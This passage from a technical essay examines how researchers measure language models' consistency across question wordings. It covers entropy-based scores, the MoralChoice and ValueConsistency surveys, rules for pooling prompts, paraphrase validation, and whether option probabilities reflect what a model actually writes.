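When there are only two actions, a model that is very uncertain under each wording can't also be very inconsistent across wordings. The pooled entropy can't exceed 1 bit, so the divergence can't exceed 1 minus the average entropy. Scherrer and colleagues count a model as uncertain when its average entropy is above 0.7, which they equate with a split of about 80% to 20%, so their logarithms must be base 2. They count it as inconsistent when its consistency is below 0.6, which means a divergence above 0.4. No model can be both, since an average entropy above 0.7 limits the divergence to less than 0.3.

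The consistency threshold is also easier to pass for models that split their probability more evenly between the actions. The model in the third row passes with 0.61, although its preferred action reverses under half the wordings. A model that always puts all its probability on one action, and reverses under only one of six wordings, scores 0.35. Its score is lower because the score depends on how much probability moves between the actions, and all of this model's probability moves when it reverses.

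### The MoralChoice survey

Scherrer and colleagues built a dataset called MoralChoice with 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly preferable, and 680 high-ambiguity ones. The pedestrian scenario is low-ambiguity. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity scenarios, and human annotators confirmed that one action was preferable. The researchers wrote 100 of the high-ambiguity scenarios by hand and used an older OpenAI model to generate more in the same style.

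Each scenario appeared in six forms, made from three question templates with the two actions in either order. The model had to answer A or B in the first template, repeat its preferred action word for word in the second, and answer yes or no in the third to whether it preferred one action to the other. The 28 models tested were available in 2023 and ranged from Google's flan-t5-small, with 80 million parameters, to GPT-4.

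In the clear-cut scenarios, most models put most of their pooled probability on the commonsense action. Six of the smallest models were much less certain, and the split identified two different causes:

| Models | Under a fixed form | Across forms |
|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 (OpenAI) | Certain | Inconsistent |
| flan-t5-small (Google), bloomz-560M, bloomz-1.1B (BigScience) | Uncertain | Consistent |

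Scherrer and colleagues read the OpenAI models' replies and found that the answers changed with the order of the options and with the template. They suggest that the lettered and repeating templates were more common in the models' training data than the yes-or-no one. The other three models' consistency is less impressive than it looks, because a model that is very uncertain under each form will necessarily score well.

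A separate analysis varied only the order of the options within each template. Cohere's command-medium and four OpenAI models (the three in the table and text-davinci-001) were sensitive to order in all three templates. Most of the 28 models were more uncertain when they had to answer yes or no.

Consistency hardly changed between the clear-cut and the hard scenarios, which suggests that it depended more on how a model handled the question forms than on how difficult the moral question was. Uncertainty did change, and most models were undecided in the hard scenarios. Seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude v1.3, were not undecided, and the pooled entropy of those seven averaged 0.7 bits.

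To find out whether models shared moral preferences, Scherrer and colleagues compared only those that were both certain and consistent in the hard scenarios. This filter is sensible because two models could otherwise agree only because both follow the order of the options, whatever their values. GPT-4, Claude v1.3, Claude Instant v1.1 and Google's text-bison-001 passed it, and the correlation between the pooled answers of any two of them was at least 0.75. For instance, all four strongly favoured refusing to help the mother die. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences explains the agreement, but they did not test this.

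The survey covered only English prompts and three handwritten templates, and the description of each scenario stayed the same. Its consistency scores therefore measure stability across layouts and option orders. A model could score well and still change its answer if the same dilemma were reworded.

### The same measure on newer models

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) applied the pooled probability to 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the three templates, both orders and the equal weights, and sampled ten replies to each form. Their 302 base scenarios came from the hard half of MoralChoice.

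For 19 of the 22 models, the median pooled probability of the action that breaks a moral rule was below 0.5, and for most developers newer releases were more decisive than older ones. Sauter and Schirmer contrast this with the uncertainty that Scherrer and colleagues found in 2023. The models have probably changed, but the newer study also used different questions. It kept only scenarios in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule, and these may be easier to decide than dilemmas where both actions do.

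The main experiment changed one morally relevant detail at a time. In one scenario, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. One variation adds that killing him could prevent further crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family". For each variation, the researchers measured how much the pooled probability of the rule-breaking action changed from the base scenario. It rose for nearly all the models, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Such a shift is not necessarily a fault, because the changed detail can be a good reason to answer differently.

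Pooling helps here because a bias that a template adds equally to both versions of a scenario cancels out in the subtraction. But it can also understate a shift, because Sauter and Schirmer followed the earlier rule of recording 0.5 for a template that drew no valid answer. If a model refuses to answer one of the three templates in both versions, and its probability rises by 15 points under the other two, the recorded shift is only 10 points. This probably has little effect on most of their results, since less than 5% of most models' answers were invalid or refusals, though Llama 2 was a clear exception.

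A second drawback is that pooling hides disagreement between different forms of a question. Sauter and Schirmer warn that a model's average near 0.5 over many scenarios may come from uncertain answers or from a mixture of confident opposite ones. To tell these apart, they count the scenarios in which the pooled probability is close to 0.5. But a pooled 0.5 within a single scenario may also come from confident opposite answers to different forms. Detecting this requires measuring the divergence between forms, but their sensitivity measures all start from the pooled probabilities.

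They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. People's choices shifted most when the person at risk was someone close (12.2 points) and least when the question stressed the consequences (8.3 points), whereas most models responded most strongly to the consequences. The comparison is slightly uneven because the participants saw only the lettered format, while the models' figures pool all six forms.

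### Choosing the weights

Pooling requires a weight for each wording. Ideally the weights would match how often people use each wording, but nobody has a good model of that. Scherrer and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the analyst and note that different weights can lead to different conclusions.

Suppose a model gives an action a probability of 0.9 under both the lettered and repeating templates and 0.2 under the yes-or-no template. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.67. If an analyst believes that users mostly ask yes-or-no questions and gives that template two thirds of the weight, the pooled probability falls to 0.43, and the model appears to prefer the other action.

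Equal weights can also favour one kind of wording, depending on which wordings the analyst includes. Adding three more versions of the lettered template would shift the pool towards the model's behaviour on lettered questions. The entropy identity holds for any weights, provided that the analyst uses the same ones for the pool, the average entropy and the divergence. The definitions by Scherrer and colleagues allow unequal weights only in the pool, so the identity would no longer hold if an analyst used them.

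Questions with known answers can be used to learn how much weight to give each wording. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's religion or the maker of a product. For each kind, they collected 40 common phrasings from Wikipedia and learned the weights that made the correct answers most probable on a training set. For religion, the phrasing "x who converted to y" received 62% of the weight. The smaller BERT model got 38.9% of the facts right with learned weights, compared with 34.7% when the five best phrasings had equal weight and 31.4% with the single best phrasing.

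This approach doesn't work for moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers to learn from. It is also better suited to measuring a model's knowledge than its consistency. Someone measuring knowledge can reasonably ignore phrasings that the model handles badly, but those phrasings are evidence of inconsistency.

### Averaging log-likelihoods instead

Jiang and colleagues also combined the prompts by another rule. They averaged the log-probabilities of each answer over the prompts and then rescaled the results to sum to one:

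$$\tilde{P}(y) = \frac{\exp\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \log P(y \mid x_i) \right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \log P(y' \mid x_i) \right)} .$$

Averaging an answer's log-probabilities across $n$ wordings is the same as multiplying its probabilities together, taking the $n$-th root and rescaling. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, calls the plain average of probabilities the most intuitive way to combine prompts. The two rules often agree, but one very small probability can make them disagree.

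Take three wordings under which answer A has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, with the rest on answer B. The plain average for A is 0.60. For the other rule, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 is 0.201, and the cube root of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 is 0.215. Rescaled, A has 0.48 and B has 0.52, so the preferred answer changes. The table shows what happens as the third probability varies and the first two stay at 0.9:

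| Third probability of A | A after averaging probabilities | A after averaging log-likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The reason is clearest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. With two answers, averaging log-likelihoods and rescaling is the same as averaging the log-odds. A probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2 and a probability of 0.01 has −4.6, so the third wording outweighs the other two combined. Log-odds fall without limit as a probability approaches zero, whereas one wording out of three can contribute at most a third to a plain average of the probabilities.

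This sensitivity can be an advantage. Jiang and colleagues print the five most probable answers that BERT gave under each of three prompts about who developed DirectX, a Microsoft product. Under "DirectX is developed by", BERT gave Intel a log-probability of −1.06 and Microsoft −2.21. Microsoft was more probable than Intel under the other two prompts, and under one of them Intel was not among the top five, so its log-probability was at most −3.19. With natural logarithms, the average probability is at least 0.149 for Intel and 0.129 for Microsoft, so averaging probabilities picks the wrong company. The average log-probability is −2.07 for Microsoft and at most −2.18 for Intel, so averaging log-probabilities correctly picks Microsoft.

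Jiang and colleagues compared the two rules on prompts mined from Wikipedia, and averaging log-probabilities gave better accuracy. They assume this is because averaging log-probabilities penalises answers that are very unlikely under even one prompt.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, explain the difference by what each rule minimises. The plain average $M$ is the distribution that minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, M)$ from the separate distributions. That minimum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the plain average naturally suits question-form consistency. Averaging log-likelihoods gives the distribution $\tilde{P}$ that minimises the average divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{P} \,\|\, P_i)$. This divergence is infinite if $\tilde{P}$ gives any probability to an answer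 that one wording rules out, so such an answer must get zero. Chan and colleagues call this rule consensus-seeking and the plain average coverage-seeking, because the plain average keeps any answer that has some probability under at least one wording.

The experiments tested pairs of prompts on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using tasks such as writing database queries and solving arithmetic problems. Consensus-seeking rules generally beat the plain average, and combining prompts often beat using the better prompt of the pair alone. The main exception was MMLU, a multiple-choice test and the task most like a survey with fixed options.

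The plain average does worse partly because Chan and colleagues define accuracy as the total probability on correct answers. By that definition, the accuracy of an equally weighted average is always the mean of the two prompts' accuracies, so it can't exceed the better one. The average can outperform both prompts if the researcher instead takes the most probable answer after averaging. Suppose the correct answers to two yes-or-no questions have probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 under one prompt and 0.4 and 0.9 under the other. Each prompt alone gets one question right, but the average gives both correct answers 0.65 and gets both right.

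For answers longer than one token, the result also depends on whether whole answers or single tokens are averaged. If both tokens of an answer have a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.1 under another, the whole answer has probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging token by token gives 0.5 for each token, and so 0.25 for the answer. Chan and colleagues found a similar gap when multiplying probabilities across prompts. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared the results with those from the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.96 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole answers and 0.09 when they multiplied at each token. The token-level method favoured bland beginnings such as "a great guy". A pool over wordings should therefore combine whole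 answers.

Averaging log-likelihoods works well for finding an answer that is plausible under every wording, as in tests of factual knowledge, where each wording gives some evidence about the same fact. It is risky when one of the wordings may be faulty, because a very low probability under that wording alone can rule out an answer. It also fails in the most inconsistent case, where a model assigns probability 1 to A under one wording and to B under another, because the product of the probabilities is then zero for both answers and no pooled distribution exists.

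Zeros are common when researchers estimate probabilities by counting replies. An action with a true probability of 0.2 is missing from a sample of five about a third of the time, and averaging log-likelihoods would then give it a pooled probability of zero by chance. Averaging probabilities is better for a survey like MoralChoice because it gives the chance of each answer under a randomly chosen wording. It is also the rule for which the entropy of the pooled answers splits into uncertainty within each wording and disagreement between wordings.

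## Which questions should get the same answer, and how much difference counts as inconsistency?

The measures described so far attribute any difference in answer probabilities across a set of prompts to the model. This is fair only if the prompts should all get the same answer, and some paraphrases and related questions should not. Even a perfect paraphrase will usually change the probabilities a little, so a researcher also has to decide how large a change counts as inconsistency.

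### Checking that paraphrases ask the same thing

Most large datasets use paraphrases generated by a language model, and the simplest way to check these is to read them. Moore and colleagues read all the English paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote for their ValueConsistency dataset. They removed three of the 657 on controversial topics for changing the meaning, and none of the 396 on uncontroversial topics. In one of the faulty pairs, one question is whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the other is whether doing so is the government's responsibility. The meanings differ because someone could favour the policy without thinking it a duty.

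Outside annotators were less satisfied with the paraphrases. For the German, Chinese and Japanese questions, Moore and colleagues showed people fluent in the language all the paraphrases of one question and asked whether they had the same meaning. The annotators said yes for 389 of 562 sets, or 69%. This is significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, which is a weak standard. However, one doubtful wording is enough to fail a whole set. If each of five wordings independently had a 93% chance of passing, about 70% of sets would pass.

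Small error rates add up in the same way when a test requires the same answer to every question in a set. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models answered each multiple-choice question in its original wording and in five generated paraphrases. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of questions. If 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning, 23% of questions would have at least one paraphrase with a different meaning. Many of these changes would not affect the answer, but others could account for some of the apparent inconsistency.

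People also disagree about which paraphrases are valid. For *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged 328 pairs of instructions for a software agent and disagreed on 39. The researchers compared those 39 with the objects in the agent's environment. They accepted 30, found 8 ambiguous about which object was meant, and rejected one that had replaced a fork with a tine. The ambiguity depends on which objects are present, so a reader who sees only the two sentences could miss it. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), which paraphrased a test of social bias, annotators disagreed often about synonyms and also about versions in African American English, a dialect in which none of them had formal expertise.

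Automatic checks are cheaper, but their scores are hard to interpret. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several on the same pairs of prompts. A model that turns sentences into lists of numbers gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.93, well above the common cut-off of 0.80. Three language models rated their similarity at 79–84%. Human annotators, who judged whether two prompts required the same task, gave 76 out of 100. These scales differ, so the gap between the scores is not an error rate, and a similarity of 0.93 doesn't mean that 93% of the pairs are equivalent. *SPARTA* (2025) notes that the usual definition of a paraphrase, another expression of the same meaning, is too broad for language models to apply reliably as judges.

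Faghih and colleagues used two checks to filter paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini first judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original. An entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, then tested each pair in both directions. Testing both directions catches paraphrases that drop a detail, such as "women's" from "Who won the women's 100 metres in 2012?", because the shorter question doesn't entail the original. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that failed the first check or scored below 0.75 on the entailment test. People reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that 92–98% were equivalent.

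A weakness of this design is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them and was one of the 13 models tested. If it rejected rewordings that were hard for it to recognise, it would look more consistent than it is. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter validation with several judges left their conclusions unchanged. They regard their results as a lower bound on the instability real users would encounter, because users' wording varies more than strictly filtered paraphrases do.

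Even paraphrases that pass can differ a little in meaning. Nuclear energy is among the ValueConsistency topics with the least consistent answers to paraphrases. One set of questions on it asks whether the benefits outweigh the "potential risks", "potential cons" or "potential hazards". High cost is a con but not a hazard, so a model whose answers shift slightly between these wordings may be reading them correctly.

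### Four kinds of consistency in ValueConsistency

Moore and colleagues measured consistency across paraphrases of a question, related questions on a topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question, and translations. Their dataset has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, or 3,793 on 180 topics without the translations. GPT-4 generated controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan.

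Answering "yes" to related questions can mean opposite things. Saying yes to factory farming, for instance, implies opposition to animal rights. The dataset therefore labels each answer as supporting or opposing the topic, and the measure compares these stances.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers randomised the order of the options and read off the probabilities of the option letters. For open-ended ones, they asked a model for arguments about the question and had Llama 3 judge which stance the text favoured. They then computed the centroid $C^*$ of the answer distributions $P_1, \dots, P_n$, which is the distribution with the lowest average Jensen-Shannon divergence from them, and used that average as the score:

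$$C^* = \arg\min_Q \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}(Q, P_i), \qquad D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}(C^*, P_i).$$

This is close to the divergence used to measure question-form consistency, which takes the plain average of the distributions instead of the centroid. Moore and colleagues do not claim that it is new.

The reported maximum score is about 0.46 with two labels and 0.56 with three, but the printed formula doesn't produce these numbers. The two-label maximum occurs when a model is certain of "supports" on half the questions and certain of "opposes" on the rest. The centroid is an even split, and each distribution has a divergence from it of 0.216 using natural logarithms, or 0.31 bits. The square root of 0.216 is 0.46, and the same calculation with three labels gives 0.56. The published scores therefore appear to be averages of the square roots of the divergences. The square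 root is easy to overlook because the `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root of the divergence.

The square root makes small divergences look larger. A score of 0.12 is about a quarter of the maximum score, but the underlying divergence is only about 7% of its maximum.

The experiment covered open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters, some smaller ones and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier. It also included 165 people, who answered only questions on controversial American topics. On those topics, the average inconsistency between related questions was:

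| Respondent | Mean | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are about as consistent as people or more so, and that base models are more consistent than tuned ones. On paraphrases, however, the tuned Llama 3 was more consistent than its base model. Across related questions, the tuned Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. GPT-4o had the smallest gap between the two kinds of topics, at about 17%.

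The labels behind that gap are imprecise because GPT-4 decided which topics were controversial. Annotators who rated the questions found 77% of the "controversial" topics controversial, but also 46% of the "uncontroversial" ones.

### When related questions deserve different answers

The tuned Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and zero on women's rights. Much of this difference could come from the questions. The euthanasia questions ask whether it is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, whether people have the right to decide how they die, whether legal euthanasia could be misused, and whether it could lead to a slippery slope. Someone who supports euthanasia but sees its risks could reasonably say yes to all five. If "yes" to the last two counts as opposition, as the labelling scheme implies, this person has three supporting answers and two opposing ones, and scores 0.44.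 On all four women's rights questions, "yes" counts as the same stance, so someone who says yes to each scores zero.

A tendency to say yes could also contribute to the gap in consistency between controversial and uncontroversial topics. "Yes" means support for 94% of the uncontroversial American questions but only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that always said yes would look consistent on most uncontroversial topics and inconsistent on many controversial ones. Moore and colleagues found a significant bias towards "yes", but overall consistency changed little when they repeated the analysis using only questions where "yes" means support. This suggests that neither the bias nor the mix of questions where "yes" means support and questions where it means opposition explains most of the inconsistency, though an overall average could hide large effects on a few topics.

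A more precise test would state how the answers to two questions should be related. In an experiment reposted on the forum LessWrong, Caspar Oesterheld distinguishes equality constraints from ordering constraints. Under an equality constraint, two equivalent questions should get equal answers on average. His example of an ordering constraint comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected you to "one-box", meaning take only that box and leave a second one behind. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it indicates about the outcome, implies one-boxing. A model should therefore be at least as confident in one-boxing as in the theory, and it could be more confident because other reasons could also support one-boxing.

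If claim $B$ implies claim $A$, a simple measure of the violation is

$$v = \max\bigl(0,\; P(B) - P(A)\bigr).$$

Suppose a model gives one-boxing a probability of 0.6 and the theory 0.4. These probabilities satisfy the constraint, so $v$ is zero. If they are swapped, $v$ is 0.2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.03 bits in both cases, so it can't distinguish a reasonable difference from an incoherent one.

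Ordering constraints apply to fewer pairs than topic consistency does, and none links the moral and legal questions about euthanasia. But where a constraint applies, breaking it is a clear fault, and researchers can generate some constraints automatically. One is that the probability of "A and B" should never exceed that of "A". A colleague of Oesterheld describes another, which needs only a one-word change. "Which of A or B is more Y?" and "Which of A or B is less Y?" should get opposite answers. The colleague reports that consistency on such pairs was surprisingly low.

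### The model with no opinion

As with question-form consistency, a model that gives "supports" a probability of 0.5 on every question gets the lowest (most consistent) score possible, so a low score can reflect indifference.

Some invented probabilities for five questions on one topic show the effect. The scores use the square root, as the published ones appear to. The last column is the score that results from replacing each distribution with its more probable answer:

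| Probability of "supports" | Score from probabilities | Score from answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The second row scores 0.12, the same as the average for the Llama 3 base model, although the preferred answer changes on two questions out of five. A model with stable opinions could also score 0.12, so we can't tell from the score alone whether a model's opinions are stable.

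This may help explain why base models scored better than tuned ones, but Moore and colleagues do not test it. The narrow range of the base model's scores fits this explanation. A model with weak preferences on every topic would never get the high scores that confident reversals produce, and small fluctuations would keep its scores above zero. Reporting the average entropy of the answer distributions alongside each score would help test this explanation.

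*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) provides evidence that a model can have low divergence without stable preferences, or vice versa. It compares models' probabilities over answer options across paraphrases of the same sentence. Several models that had only been pretrained looked consistent because their Kullback-Leibler divergence was below 0.15. But the correlation between their rankings of the options was below 0.2 on average, so an option that ranked high under one wording often ranked low under another. Qwen-7b-base was the only model with reasonably stable preferences, with a rank correlation above 0.73, yet its divergence was above 0.5, which placed it among the less consistent models by that measure.

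Oesterheld corrects for indifference by dividing a model's inconsistency by how much its answers vary overall. In his experiment, models rated critiques on philosophical and other conceptual topics from 0 to 1. He used a model to reword 398 of the critiques slightly and approved each rewording by hand. For a critique with $n$ sampled ratings averaging $\bar{x}$, and a rewording with $n$ ratings averaging $\bar{y}$, the inconsistency is

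$$\frac{(\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2 - (s_x^2 + s_y^2)/n}{\sigma^2},$$

which he averages over the critiques. Here $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the sample variances of the two sets of ratings, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. The subtraction removes the difference that sampling noise would create even if the model treated both versions alike.

Suppose one model rates everything close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a rewording typically moves its rating by 0.01. Another model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, and a rewording typically moves them by 0.04. Ignoring sampling noise, the first model's squared shift is 16 times smaller, so it looks more consistent even though it barely distinguishes good critiques from bad ones. Dividing each squared shift by the variance of that model's ratings reverses the order, giving an inconsistency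 of 1 for the first model and 0.04 for the second. Oesterheld notes that this correction is also flawed because it rewards a model for using extreme ratings such as 0 and 1, which may be easy to repeat across rewordings.

He wanted to find out whether consistency could serve as a training signal for philosophical competence, where correct answers are often unknown. Across 32 models, less consistent models also tended to rank critiques less accurately, with a correlation of 0.38. Including one extremely inconsistent model reduced the correlation to 0.19, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.24 across 116 combinations of prompt and sampling temperature for GPT-5 Nano, and only 0.03 across 105 combinations for Claude Haiku 3, an older model. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. Any real relationship seems too weak for consistency to serve as a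 proxy for competence at these sample sizes.

One could apply the same correction to ValueConsistency by comparing how much a model's answers vary within topics with how much they vary between topics. A model that splits its probability about evenly between the possible answers to every question would then get no credit for varying little.

### The comparison with people

Moore and colleagues coded each person's yes-or-no answer as a probability of 1 or 0 but kept the models' graded probabilities, so the human and model results are not directly comparable.

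A person who answers five questions on a topic with yes or no can score only 0, 0.27 or 0.44. One answer that differs from the other four gives 0.27, close to the human average of 0.29. Someone who leans 60% towards support on four questions and 40% on the fifth would score 0.27 if the answers were recorded as yes or no, but only 0.05 if they were recorded as probabilities. Yes-or-no coding can also hide a change, as in the row with 0.90 and 0.60, so it doesn't make every person look less consistent.

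Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimate people's inconsistency. When they instead compared people and models by the entropy of their answers, which ignores the models' probabilities, the difference in consistency was smaller. The test also favoured people in one way, because each person in the paraphrase group answered all the paraphrases of a question in one survey and could remember earlier answers or notice the repetition. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models were more consistent than people.

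### How large a shift matters

There is no natural threshold at which a shift in probability becomes inconsistency. *Compared to What?* offers a relative standard, comparing the shift caused by a meaningful change with the shift caused by a paraphrase of similar size.

The researchers developed it to test claims of bias. In 919 medical exam questions where the patient's gender should not matter, swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without this baseline, the effect of swapping the gender would have looked like gender bias. The average Jensen-Shannon divergences were also similar, at 0.101 for gender swaps and 0.096 for paraphrases. In a 70-billion-parameter version, swapping the gender changed 7.4% of answers and paraphrasing changed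 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

For each prompt $x_i$, the test compares the two divergences directly:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{JSD}(P_{x_i}, P_{x_i'}) - \mathrm{JSD}(P_{x_i}, P_{x_i''}),$$

where $x_i'$ contains the meaningful change, $x_i''$ is the paraphrase, and $P$ is the answer distribution for each prompt. If the average of $\Delta_i$ is reliably above zero, the meaningful change has an effect beyond that of rewording. Both edits should alter a similar share of the tokens, because longer edits cause larger shifts. When paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed about 6% of its answers on whether the patient could manage at home. When they altered 60%, it changed 14%.

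The researchers then reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They ran 120 tests with two Llama models, and only five effects were significantly larger than those of matched paraphrases. All five came from adding expressive language, such as exclamations, to the smaller model's prompts. The researchers also tried a weaker standard, the variation between repeated answers to an unchanged prompt. The effect exceeded this variation in 14 of 24 combinations of change, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. Using only the weaker standard would therefore have made ordinary sensitivity to wording look like a response to gender or style.

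This standard works only if the paraphrases preserve meaning. If they don't, the baseline rises and a real effect becomes harder to detect. One of the published paraphrases replaces "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache", which a doctor might read as more severe. The researchers accept that no rewording of a medical description is certain to preserve its meaning, and they warn that a null result doesn't rule out an effect. The reanalysis had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects. Matching by length also failed for many of the largest edits. Of 196 paraphrases that were supposed to alter more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 came within half a percentage point of their target, and the rest altered too few tokens.

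A statistically significant shift can still be small. In 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, swapping the gender changed Qwen3-32B's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The extra divergence was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was highly significant. Divergence doesn't show the direction of a shift, but a further analysis found that changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely changed an answer because the log-odds varied far more between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20.

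A change that ought to reverse the answer is a possible baseline for judging whether a model is too sensitive to paraphrases, since paraphrases can't be their own baseline. As a check on their method, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 87% of the time, compared with about 3% for paraphrases. A researcher could report the same comparison for any prompt set where such a change is available.

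How much sensitivity is acceptable also depends on how a system chooses its answers and what they are used for. If a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, a system that always takes the most probable answer will still answer "yes". A system that samples its answers from these probabilities will answer "no" three times as often, which could matter a lot if the question is whether a patient needs to see a doctor.

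## Do log-likelihoods show what the model would actually answer?

Option scoring gives the probabilities of answers that a researcher has listed in advance. Users see only what the model writes, which may match none of the listed wordings, or may open with "Sure" or a refusal. The option probabilities often disagree with the written answers, and when they do, a consistency score computed from them doesn't describe what the model would actually answer.

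### One answer, several wordings

The probabilities of all possible replies sum to one, so two ways of saying the same thing take probability from each other. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what to use to submerge yourself in water, with options including "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't listed, and leave so little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" scores higher. They also report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the other option was written "U.S. of A."

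Their remedy divides an option's probability by its probability after a neutral text $x_0$ that leaves out the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)} .$$

An unusual phrase has a low probability after the neutral text too, so dividing by that probability compensates for its rarity. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33% to 58%. But on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 58% to 54%.

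Dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a neutral text does little for a measure that compares the answer's log-likelihood under two prompts. If the neutral text is the same for both prompts, the denominator cancels and the change in log-likelihood stays the same. A bigger problem for measuring consistency is that rewording a question can change which phrase the model is most likely to use. Suppose a model answers "Should I tell a white lie?" with "No" (probability 0.6), "I wouldn't" (0.2) or "Yes" (0.2), and answers "Would you tell a white lie?" with "No" (0.2), "I wouldn't" (0.6) or "Yes" (0.2). It answers against lying with probability 0.8 both times. But a researcher who scores only "Yes" and "No" will see the rescaled probability of "No" fall from 0.75 to 0.5. The resulting Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.05 bits comes entirely from phrasing.

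Summing the probabilities of all equivalent strings would solve this, but nobody can list them all. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to tell when the problem can be ignored. One minus the total probability of the listed options is the most that unlisted synonyms could hold. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options, counting synonyms toward the options they match cannot change which option is most probable. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remainder is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, so "whirlpool bath" stays the top choice. The probabilities could still be off by up to 0.1, which matters more for measuring a divergence than for identifying the top choice.

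Listing the options in the prompt and adding a solved example brought nearly all the probability onto the options. For instruction-tuned models given two examples, probability placed on synonyms of the options could have changed at most 5% of the choices. But two older models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when they gave the options the least probability. A high total probability on the options shows that the model follows the format, but not that it picks a sensible option.

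Later evidence suggests that split wordings are mainly a problem for small models and base models. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities of every first token that could begin a correct answer. In one case where the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, these tokens had a total probability of 0.50, divided mostly among "Saint", "St" and "C". The most probable token was "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.31, so the model got the question wrong.

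Yeom and colleagues looked at errors where the model started on a different answer despite giving the right one a good share of the probability. In these cases, the largest instruction-tuned models put almost all of the right answer's probability on one wording. The share was 99% in Llama-3.1-70B and 100% in Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 81% and 76% in their base versions. Comparing a base model with its tuned version on the probability of a fixed string can therefore make the base model look less decided than it is.

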